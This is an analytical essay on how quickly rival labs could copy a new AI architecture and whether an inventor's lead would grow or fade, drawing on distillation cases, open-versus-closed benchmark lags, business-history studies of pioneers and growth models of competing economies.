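Training on a rival's outputs, often called distillation, can copy some of a model's abilities but not its architecture. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, or some 4 billion tokens, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The version with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. All of them kept Qwen2.5's architecture. Similarly, if a lab trained a transformer on the outputs of a model with a more efficient architecture,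 the transformer would gain some of that model's abilities but would not need less computation. If the new model's advantage were that it kept learning on the job, a rival could use its outputs to copy things it had learned, but would still have to work out how it learned them.

Labs complain that rivals train on their models' outputs without permission. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would come to about 100 billion tokens if each exchange had 10,000. According to Fast Company Middle East, somebody allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out why it works so well. A lab could prevent most of this by keeping its best model to itself, but then it couldn't earn money by selling access.

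Anyone who downloads a model's weights also needs software to run them, so an open release normally reveals every operation in the network. The developer can still withhold the training data and the failed experiments.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that stealing GPT-4's weights without learning how the model was built would not have helped China much. He was more worried about algorithmic secrets, many of which an employee could explain in a short conversation. He also mentions a Chinese national whom US authorities arrested for stealing AI code from Google.

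### From Google's paper to ChatGPT

Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer in June 2017, along with code. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

Rivals could copy the transformer immediately, since anyone could run the code. The first GPT came a year later, but OpenAI had used that year to find a new use for the design. It trained a one-stack version on thousands of books and then adapted it to other tasks. Google released BERT, a transformer for analyzing text, in October 2018. Its researchers had invented the architecture, but that gave the company no lasting lead in language models.

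This case shows how quickly a published design can spread. How long a lead lasts depends partly on who makes the discovery. A leading closed lab would probably not publish a new architecture today. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that such labs had stopped publishing their advances, and that most progress in algorithms now happened inside them. But if Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek made the discovery and handled it like their recent open models, rivals would have the design on the day of release.

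### Rebuilding a breakthrough from partial information

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a closer parallel to a secret architecture. After DeepMind presented its results in late 2020, outsiders knew that the network used attention and had a component that handled rotated molecules consistently, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published the details in July 2021, on the same day the team published its paper, so nobody knows how long the team would have taken to close the remaining gap without them.

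OpenAI changed its training method for o1, using trial and error to teach the model to write a long chain of thought before answering. It released a preview on 12 September 2024, but described the method only in general terms and showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

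A similar product appeared after about four months, but matching o1's abilities took longer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared the models on a set of benchmarks from that period. R1 started 12.1 points behind o1, and an update closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1's preview.

DeepSeek also had earlier clues and research to draw on in September. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier publications and hiring had pointed towards reasoning, and that every major lab was publishing related research by mid-2024. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Both points suggest that more than four months passed between OpenAI's discovery and DeepSeek's copy.

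Epoch AI heard a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Even if that is true, Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025. A lab can understand a rival's method long before it has a competing product.

### How far behind followers are now

Most measurements of copying speed compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

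The UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later measurements with similar results.

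| Measurement | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI's cyber tests | models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI's cyber tests | June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 |

The general index probably makes open models look better than they are. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Developers can train specifically for tasks like those in a public test. Leading closed labs also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's model was the best open model at developing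 software exploits but far behind the leading American models.

Cloutier and colleagues say that open models caught up about twice as fast in each recent period of AI development as in the one before. Their periods are early scaling, reasoning and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Open models took 8.5 months to close the gap in reasoning. In the agent period, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but an open model took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three periods are too few to establish a rule, especially when the authors choose where each one begins. As far as outsiders know, none of the periods began with a new architecture.

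An inventor's nearest rival is usually another closed lab, and the leading model changes often. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks.

That figure understates how long companies led, because many models lost first place to a newer one from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and o1 then led for 98, so the company held first place for 194 days after it introduced reasoning models. It also led from April to at least October 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession. Some new leaders were only slightly ahead of the model they replaced. GPT-5 Pro scored less than one point above GPT-5, well within the margin of error.

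### Why a new architecture could take longer to copy

DeepSeek could build R1 quickly because it started from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model it had finished in December 2024, and trained it further. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ in total, so DeepSeek had done roughly four-fifths of the computation before it applied the new method.

A lab that copied a new architecture would usually have to train a network from the beginning. A new training run typically takes three months, according to Epoch AI, and the lab would first need experiments to find settings that work. Converting an existing model is faster but unreliable, since it worked for Ant Group's LLaDA2.0 but failed at MiniMax.

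The measured lags also depend on distillation to an unknown extent. After a change of architecture, a follower could use distillation to keep up on benchmarks without knowing anything about the new design, but each of its training runs would still cost as much as before.

Another problem is the way people measure lags. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two lags can differ greatly after a sudden jump. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Suppose followers improve at that rate and are 8 points behind, the average gap in early 2026. They would need about seven months to reach the leader's present score. If a new architecture suddenly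 raised the leader's score by another 14 points, they would need 19 months. Yet on the day after the jump, followers would still be at the level the leader had reached about four months earlier.

AISI also says that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Those jumps were among the largest AISI has seen, and the models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before them.

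The chips and engineers that labs already have would make copying easier than in the past, and so would AI systems that can help run the experiments.

Rivals might take about ten months to copy a new architecture after learning that it works. This rough estimate adds the seven months that outsiders spent imitating AlphaFold 2 to the three months of a large training run. A detailed paper could cut the time to four or five months, and strict secrecy could extend it well beyond a year. The estimate is weak because it relies on a single scientific program, which its imitators did not fully match.

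The inventor may also start benefiting before anyone else knows about the design. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. A lab that used a new kind of model privately for seven months could add that time to its lead.

### Pioneers in ordinary markets

Business history also suggests that followers can overtake inventors. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Many earlier studies had asked surviving companies whether they had been pioneers. In the best-known database, 52% of businesses said they had, sometimes several in the same market.

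Golder and Tellis instead identified the first seller in each category from published records. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reports that they used 1,500 articles and 275 books and found that 47% of pioneers failed. They also found a much lower average market share for pioneers than the roughly 30% reported in surveys of existing companies. Early market leaders, which entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, did far better in the long run.

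Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built the first working mainframe computer, ENIAC, and Remington-Rand made the first commercial sale in 1951. IBM entered the market two years later and dominated it by 1955. Google's position after 2017 was like the university's, since it had invented the transformer but another organisation made the product that defined the market.

Critics dispute the 47% failure rate. One of them, Rooney, told the Los Angeles Times that it was too high because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. A small group with a new AI architecture might also disappear as a company by selling itself to a large lab for billions of dollars, and few founders would consider that a failure.

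Cahill (1996), in *Pioneer advantage*, argues that pioneers keep their advantage only if they continually improve their product and set it apart from later ones. Otherwise followers can "imitate and improve". Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, add that a late entrant can win through its own innovation, as Gillette did against Star, the pioneer in razors. By the same logic, a follower in AI might overtake the inventor of a new architecture by finding the refinement that makes it practical.

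The comparison with consumer goods probably makes copying look too easy. A competitor can buy a razor or a photocopier and take it apart, but a customer of a closed AI model sees only its answers. The 13-year average is also a poor guide to timing in an industry where companies release new models every few months.

### Could secrecy preserve a lead?

GPT-4 is the main evidence that a lead can last. According to Epoch AI, it stayed at the top for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it. That is 3.6 times as long as any model since. Open models took even longer to catch up, with Meta's largest Llama 3 model matching GPT-4 after more than a year, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

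OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture or size, but as Situational Awareness notes, the basic idea of scaling up transformers on internet text was public. OpenAI's lead must have come from some mixture of scale, data, unpublished details and an early start, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Leads since then have been shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that either GPT-4 was an unusually large advance or competition has become much fiercer. If the first explanation is right, another unusually large advance could give its developer a year's lead.

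Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to matter more as time went on. He argued that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to a country as 10 to 100 times more computing power, and predicted "far more divergence" between labs and countries. His reasoning starts from an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year. If rivals learn every improvement after a delay of $L$ years, the leader's advantage from methods is

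$$10^{0.5L}$$

| Delay before rivals learn each improvement | Advantage in computing power |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

His figures therefore hold only if secrets last two to four years or a breakthrough is much larger than the usual yearly progress. He expected such breakthroughs because he thought developers who relied on scaling alone would run out of text to train on.

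By his own account, labs in 2024 were nowhere near this level of secrecy. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, researchers talked about them at parties, and companies barely checked whom they hired. He thought this could change, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough. Some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away their whole advantage in an hour's conversation. But unlike a trading firm, an AI lab usually sells the public access to its models, which shows rivals what is possible.

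Epoch's figure for the general lag rose only from three months to four, which doesn't look like the divergence Aschenbrenner predicted. But he expected divergence only if labs protected their secrets, so this doesn't test his prediction well. Followers may also have kept up by training on the leaders' outputs.

Unlike the steady progress in the table, a new architecture can deliver its whole benefit at once. Even if rivals took only four months to copy an architecture with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, the inventor would have the full tenfold advantage for those four months. That is enough time for one large training run, and perhaps for using the resulting model to find the next improvement.

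## Whether established labs would overtake the inventor

A tenfold gain for four months is worth most to an inventor that can already afford large training runs. A small company could have the better design and still train the weaker model. On one view, the gain from a new architecture therefore goes to whoever holds the computing power, data, staff and users, regardless of who invented it. The opposing view is that established labs have organised their work around the transformer, and that such firms often adapt badly when a product changes.

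### How EMI lost the CAT scanner

The economist David Teece made the classic argument for the first view in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), which he later revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. He wanted to show how "a fast second or even a slow third" could do better than the inventor (quoted in *Appropriability and Firm Strategy*).

His main example is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, did the research behind it, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. General Electric began taking orders for a rival scanner in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost the market lead. In 1979, Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. That same year, the collapse of EMI's scanner business drove the company into a takeover.

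The scanner was far more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply. General Electric already sold and serviced medical machines, and its engineers could copy the scanner's main features once it was on sale. Teece uses the term complementary assets for the things a firm needs besides the idea to make money from it, such as a service network. If an invention is easy to copy and a few firms control a specialised asset it needs, those firms can take most of the profit. An inventor with a strong patent or a well-kept secret has time to build or buy the assets it lacks, or can license the invention.

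A new AI architecture falls between these cases, because its inventor might keep it secret for months but probably not for many years. Computing power also fits Teece's categories badly. He expects general-purpose assets to give their owners little advantage, since anyone can get them. Graphics processors are general-purpose, but the largest data centres are so expensive and take so long to build that their owners have much of the power he attributes to owners of specialised assets. He suggests that an inventor buy scarce capacity before announcing the invention. For an AI company, that would mean signing long contracts for chips before publishing an impressive result.

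Later writers have added many cases to Teece's. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation*, list AltaVista, which lost to Google in internet search, and Friendster and MySpace, which lost to Facebook. These cases support the claim that inventors can lose, but not the claim that owners of complementary assets win, because Google and Facebook had few such assets when they started. A list of inventors that lost also can't show how often inventors win.

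### When established firms miss a change

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes a kind of change that established firms handle badly. It separates a product's parts from the links between them, and uses "architecture" to mean the links in any product, from fans to aircraft. The last column of the table lists possible equivalents in AI.

| Kind of change | What changes | Henderson and Clark's example | Possible AI equivalent |
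|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Parts improve | A stronger motor in a ceiling fan | Grouped-query attention |
| Modular | The idea behind one part | Digital instead of analogue telephone dialling | Recurrent layers in a hybrid |
| Architectural | The links between parts | A portable fan | Familiar layers in a system that keeps learning from its users |
| Radical | Parts and links | Central air conditioning | A brain-like learning algorithm |

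Established firms struggle with radical change, but they can at least see that it is radical, whereas a change in the links between components can look minor. Xerox invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers, yet it took almost eight years to produce a competitive model after rivals introduced small, reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, and it lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to sell it, while Sony sold one using technology licensed from RCA.

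Henderson and Clark attribute this to how firms store knowledge. Once a design has become standard, a firm divides its engineers by component, and the engineers learn whom to talk to and what to ignore. These habits save time while the links between components stay the same, but mislead the engineers when those links change. One carmaker's engineers used their normal methods to design a bonnet in a new, lighter steel, and it shook with the engine's vibrations. Nobody knew quite why those methods had always worked with ordinary steel.

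Something similar may explain Olmo Hybrid's poor results in competition mathematics, since its team had reused training data prepared for a transformer.

Henderson and Clark ran a fuller test by studying the makers of machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four changes in how the machines' parts worked together, and each time a new entrant took the lead. Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several such examples, so their study doesn't show how often established firms fail. The new entrants also weren't all small companies, since one was Canon, already a well-known camera maker.

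### Which case a new architecture resembles

Hybrids have so far followed Teece's pattern. Nvidia and IBM did not invent Mamba, but both now build large models with its successor, Mamba-2. The established developers could replace some attention layers while keeping their data, most of their training methods and their customers.

A system that keeps learning after release would change much more of a lab's work. Today a lab trains a model, tests it, and then serves the same parameters to everyone. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and thousands of users can share one copy. If each user had a separate copy and learning changed all its parameters, a thousand users would need 200 terabytes. To avoid this, the lab would have to store only small differences between copies, or let one customer's experience affect the answers that others get. It would also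 have to keep testing the system after approving it, because the system would keep changing. Research, testing and serving customers would depend on each other in new ways, and Henderson and Clark expect established firms to struggle with that kind of change.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, one of the leaders of pre-training for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation, a start-up that wants to build such a system. According to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), they put architecture, optimisation and systems engineers in one team so that internal boundaries wouldn't split the work. Anil wants to design pre-training and reinforcement learning together, instead of adding one after the other. He also insists that a design is worthless in practice if it runs badly on real hardware.

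An established lab could set up the same kind of team, and the leading labs are looking for new ideas. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that human-level AI still needs one or two big ideas. So these labs are less likely than RCA to ignore a promising design. But they could still be slow to use it, as Xerox was with small copiers even after it could no longer ignore them.

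The transformer's history doesn't fit either theory neatly. Google invented it and had the chips, data and users, yet OpenAI overtook Google. That is the kind of failure Henderson and Clark describe. But OpenAI relied on the assets of an established firm, Microsoft, which provided billions of dollars and data centres.

### What carries over from the transformer

How far an established lab's assets help depends on the size of the change.

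| Asset | Useful for a hybrid? | Useful for a different way of learning? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chips | Yes | Yes, if it relies on large multiplications |
| Text, images and video | Yes | Probably, but it may need far less |
| Training environments | Yes | Yes, and perhaps more than today |
| Evaluations | Yes | Partly, since few measure learning over months |
| Customers | Yes | Yes, if the system can do their present tasks |
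| Optimised code | Partly | Probably little |
| Transformer-only chips | No | No |
| Tools for inspecting models | Partly | Unknown |

Training environments are programs that give a model tasks and check its results. A lab with thousands of them for programming and office work could use the same tasks to train a system that learns entirely from experience. The lab's customers are also likely to stay if the new system accepts the same requests, because they would hardly need to change their own software.

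The code that runs models quickly carries over less easily to a new architecture. MiniMax would have had to rework its methods for reusing stored results and drafting tokens before it could run a hybrid efficiently. Open-source software has reduced this problem for linear attention, since anyone can now download fast versions of the main layers, but it doesn't help with a design that only one company has seen.

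Chips that run only transformers carry the greatest risk if the architecture changes. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer's operations built into its circuits, and described it as a bet that the transformer would last. Sohu cannot run recurrent networks, a limitation Etched accepted in return for speed. A firm that filled its data centres with such chips would have to replace them to adopt a different architecture, and might delay the change for that reason. The leading labs hardly face this problem today, because they rely mainly on Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's own chips, which can run many kinds of network. Those chips still suit some designs better than others, as the hardware lottery suggests.

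Researchers inspect a model partly by reading its attention weights, but recurrent layers have none. Other methods carry over better. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, copied the output of recurrent layers from one prompt to another to trace how hybrids look up a fact. Reading a model's chain of thought is simpler, but researchers couldn't do that if the model reasoned in vectors instead of written text. A lab that refused to release a system it couldn't inspect might then lose time to a less careful newcomer.

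### Turning a trained transformer into a hybrid

An established lab may even be able to keep its trained models. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng et al., 2026) and its follow-up, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang et al., 2026), describe how to replace most of a transformer's attention layers without training a new model from scratch. The experiments mainly used Alibaba's small Qwen3 models. The follow-up gives the amount of training text for each stage.

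1. The researchers give every attention layer a linear-attention substitute, which starts with copies of the original's query, key and value matrices. They freeze the original model and train each substitute to produce the same output as the layer it may replace. This takes 320 million tokens.
2. They choose which layers will keep full attention. This takes 20 million tokens.
3. They assemble the hybrid and train all of it to give the same probabilities for the next token as the original model. This takes a billion tokens.
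4. They train it on longer texts with ordinary next-token prediction, using another billion tokens.

The total is about 2.3 billion tokens. Alibaba trained the original Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, some 15,000 times as many.

The second stage is the difficult one. A model with 28 layers that keeps seven of them has 1,184,040 possible combinations, far too many to test. The first paper therefore mixes the two versions of each layer, with a weight $\alpha$ on full attention and $1-\alpha$ on its substitute. If the outputs of the two versions differ by a squared distance of $D$ on average, the mixture is off by $(1-\alpha)^2D$. The search looks for the weights that minimise

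$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(1-\alpha_l)^2D_l+\lambda\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\lambda$ is a price for using full attention. The best weight for a layer is $1-\lambda L/(2D_l)$, or zero if that is negative. With 28 layers and a price of 0.1, a layer with $D=7$ gets a weight of 0.8 and one with $D=2$ gets 0.3. The researchers keep full attention in the seven layers with the highest weights. They measure the differences on long documents with hidden passwords, so that layers needed for finding distant facts get high weights.

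In this formula, each weight depends only on its own layer, but in a real hybrid an error in an early layer also changes what all later layers receive. The second paper accounts for this by picking seven layers at random, running the complete hybrid, and adjusting both the model and the chances of picking each layer. A 1.7-billion-parameter model converted this way scored 74.5 on the RULER long-text tests, compared with 73.1 for the first method and 67.5 for evenly spaced attention layers.

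The number of attention layers matters more than the method of choosing them. The table shows RULER scores for the same model with two substitutes for attention. Gated DeltaNet overwrites old entries, while gated linear attention only fades them.

| Layers with full attention | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| All (the original model) | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Half | 76.9 | 80.7 |
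| A quarter | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| A seventh | 60.1 | 64.5 |
| None | 9.6 | 21.9 |

Most general ability survives the conversion. With a quarter of the attention layers left, the converted model averaged 63.4% on common-sense questions, against 62.0% for the original, and processed 256,000 tokens 2.8 times as fast. The losses were in precise recall. The score fell from 95.7 to 58.8 on a test of following a chain of variables that refer to each other.

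A large lab could train a converted model on far more than 2.3 billion tokens, which might recover much of this. But it might also run into the problems MiniMax had when it tried to convert a much larger model. Neither paper focuses on long written reasoning, where MiniMax's hybrid was weakest.

Conversion can help newcomers too, because anyone can start from an open-weight model. Subquadratic, a start-up with $29 million in seed funding, built its model SubQ from one, according to The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*.

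The method depends on a close match between the old and new networks. The first stage needs an old layer for each new layer to imitate, and the third needs both models to predict the next token. LeCun's JEPA predicts vectors, so it has no token probabilities to match. A system that learns continually poses a deeper problem, because a frozen transformer can show it what to answer but not how to change after a mistake, and that ability is what would make the new system valuable. The old model could still write practice material or grade answers, but the lab would have to train the new system, so its existing models would give it much less of a head start.

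### A newcomer with a hundredth of the computing power

Suppose a newcomer has an architecture with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain and trains it with 10²⁴ operations. An established rival trains a transformer with 10²⁶. The newcomer's model is as good as a transformer trained with 10²⁵ operations, so it is still ten times behind. In general, the newcomer's position relative to its rival is

$$R=\frac{G\,C_{\text{newcomer}}}{C_{\text{rival}}}$$

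where $G$ is the gain and $C$ is the computing power each side uses. The newcomer is ahead when $R$ is above 1. With a hundredth of the rival's computing power, it needs a gain of more than 100.

| Gain | Before the rival copies the design | After the rival copies it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 times behind | 100 times behind |
| 100 | Level | 100 times behind |
| 1,000 | 10 times ahead | 100 times behind |

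Once both sides use the new design, they differ only in computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a 100-fold lead equals almost three years of growth. If the design's benefit grows with scale, an established lab with more computing power gains more from it than the inventor did.

Comparing total computing power overstates the gap, though, because an established lab also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. Suppose the rival owns a hundred times as many chips as the newcomer but uses only a tenth of them for its largest training run. If the newcomer uses half of its chips for a single run, the rival's run is only 20 times as large, and a gain of more than twentyfold would put the newcomer ahead. A good early result could also help the newcomer raise money. If investors paid for ten times as many chips before the rival copied the design, the original tenfold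 gain would bring the newcomer level by total computing power and ahead in the largest run.

The calculation applies only if a transformer could match the new system's results by using more computation. If it could not, more computing power would not help the rival until it had copied the new design.

### What the new companies have to spend

Investors have already given large sums to companies looking for something beyond today's language models. Most of the amounts below come from Transformer. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, announced its first funding round that September, and press reports described the second in April 2025.

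| Company | What it is working on | Funding rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Has published almost nothing about its methods | $1 billion and $2 billion |
| AMI Labs | LeCun's world models | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Silver's learning from experience, without human data | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | World models that generate scenes | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
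| Subquadratic | A form of sparse attention | $29 million |

These sums are small next to the budgets of the largest technology firms. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $52 billion for 2024, or about $1 billion a week. Much of it went on data centres and servers, and the company has spent far more since.

But a billion dollars is enough for the company to test whether its design works at a scale that no university can afford. At the commenter's rate for Byrnes's scenario, roughly $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, the full sum would pay for about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 15 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Salaries, data and failed experiments would use up much of the money, and the rest would not be enough to serve hundreds of millions of users.

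A start-up with a convincing result would then need an established firm's data centres, or enough money to build its own. Teece warns that a partner that supplies a scarce asset may copy the technology and become a competitor. Safe Superintelligence already faces a version of this risk, because in 2025 it agreed to use Google's chips for its research. A company can rent chips without explaining its design to their owner, and it can show investors a model's results without telling them how the model works. A sale or a close partnership would reveal much more, but it might be the quickest way to get a hundred times as much computing power before a rival worked out the design.

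## Whether a lead would grow or fade

An inventor that got enough computing power, from a partner or its own data centres, could train the best model in the world. How long it stayed ahead would depend on how quickly its lead produced further gains and how quickly rivals could copy them.

### The simplest model of a lead

Suppose $g$ is the leader's lead, in months of progress. A lead can feed on itself, for example when a better model earns money that buys more chips. Meanwhile rivals close some of the gap by copying. If both effects are proportional to the lead, then

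$$\frac{dg}{dt}=(f-d)\,g\qquad\text{and so}\qquad g(t)=g_0\,e^{(f-d)t}$$

where $g_0$ is the lead at the start, $t$ the time in years, $f$ the strength of the feedback and $d$ the speed of copying. The lead grows if $f$ is larger than $d$ and fades if it is smaller.

A lab that starts six months ahead with $f=0.5$ would see its lead grow by 65% in a year if rivals copied none of its improvements. If an improvement takes ten months on average to reach rivals, as a new architecture might, $d$ is 12/10, or 1.2. If it stays secret for four years on average, $d$ is 0.25.

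| Average copying time | $f-d$ | Lead at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | −0.7 | 6 months | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 years | +0.25 | 6 months | 7.7 | 9.9 | 16.3 |

Whether a lead grows or fades does not depend on its initial size. A much better architecture would put its developer further ahead at first, but the lead would still fade if copying outpaced feedback. To give a lasting advantage, the architecture would also have to raise $f$, perhaps by producing systems that are better at AI research, or lower $d$ by being unusually hard to copy. With a copying time of ten months, $f$ would have to exceed 1.2, meaning the lead would have to more than triple every year without copying.

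### RAND's model of two economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) builds a larger model of the same kind for the research institute RAND. The model represents two competing economies that use AGI. It doesn't include laboratories or architectures, so its results apply to a race between AI companies only by analogy.

In this model, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and nothing the follower could realistically do would close the gap in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this concerns only resources, which the leader may be unable or unwilling to turn into political control.

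The model tracks four gaps, each the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and a gap of 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

| Gap | What it measures | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | How capable the AI systems are | Experience from using AI, and perhaps AI that improves AI | Copying |
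| Deployment | How widely the economy uses AI | Better technology | Imitation, saturated markets and scarce hardware |
| Hardware | Chips, data centres and energy | Investment out of higher income | The follower's own building |
| Capital | Other equipment and buildings per person | Higher income | Wear and ageing |

Once the leader's head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether the gaps grow:

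$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\lambda_x x+\beta z\qquad\qquad\frac{dz}{dt}=\rho x+\lambda_z z$$

Here $x$ is the technology gap and $z$ is the deployment gap. The two $\lambda$s are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. $\beta$ is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and $\rho$ is how strongly better technology increases that use.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both $\lambda$s are −0.2, so either gap alone would shrink by about a fifth each year. But $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9. If the two gaps start equal, each grows at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 times its size, as in the simple model with $f=0.9$ and $d=0.2$, and the lead doubles every year. In general, when both $\lambda$s are negative, the lead grows if $\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z$. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

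A second loop works when hardware is scarce. Scarcity slows the leader down, because it cannot use more AI than its chips allow. But the leader also has more income to spend on chips, which let it use more AI and learn more from it, and this raises its income again. If $\mu$ is the effect of the income gap on hardware investment and $\lambda_h$ the rate at which the hardware gap shrinks by itself, the lead grows when

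$$\beta\mu>\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

This loop tends to be slow. With $\beta=0.5$, $\mu=0.05$, $\lambda_x=-0.1$ and $\lambda_h=-0.2$, and with other capital adjusting quickly, the gap grows by about 3.5% a year and takes 20 years to double.

The third possibility is that $\lambda_x$ is positive. The technology gap then widens by itself, because better AI helps the leader advance faster than the follower can copy its results. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, though a small positive value would produce only slow growth.

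### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the right values for these numbers, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with values drawn at random from chosen ranges. These are the most important ranges.

| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the technology gap by itself, $\lambda_x$ | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research results, and projections of automated AI research |
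| Growth of the deployment gap by itself, $\lambda_z$ | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| Growth of the hardware gap by itself, $\lambda_h$ | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from use, $\beta$, and its return effect, $\rho$ | 0 to 1 | No data |
| Effect of income on hardware, $\mu$ | 0.003 to 0.1 | Today's cloud spending up to wartime mobilisation |
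| Output of an AI worker relative to a person | 1 to 16 | Up to four times the hours and four times the efficiency |

In each run, the leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Capital adjusted quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the rest. The results below are for the end of year 20, averaged over all 4,000 runs.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The gap tends to close | 21% |
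| The gap tends to grow, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's | 28% |
| The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap is growing, but few people would call a 30% lead dominance. So about half of the runs, rather than four-fifths, end with one side clearly in control of most resources.

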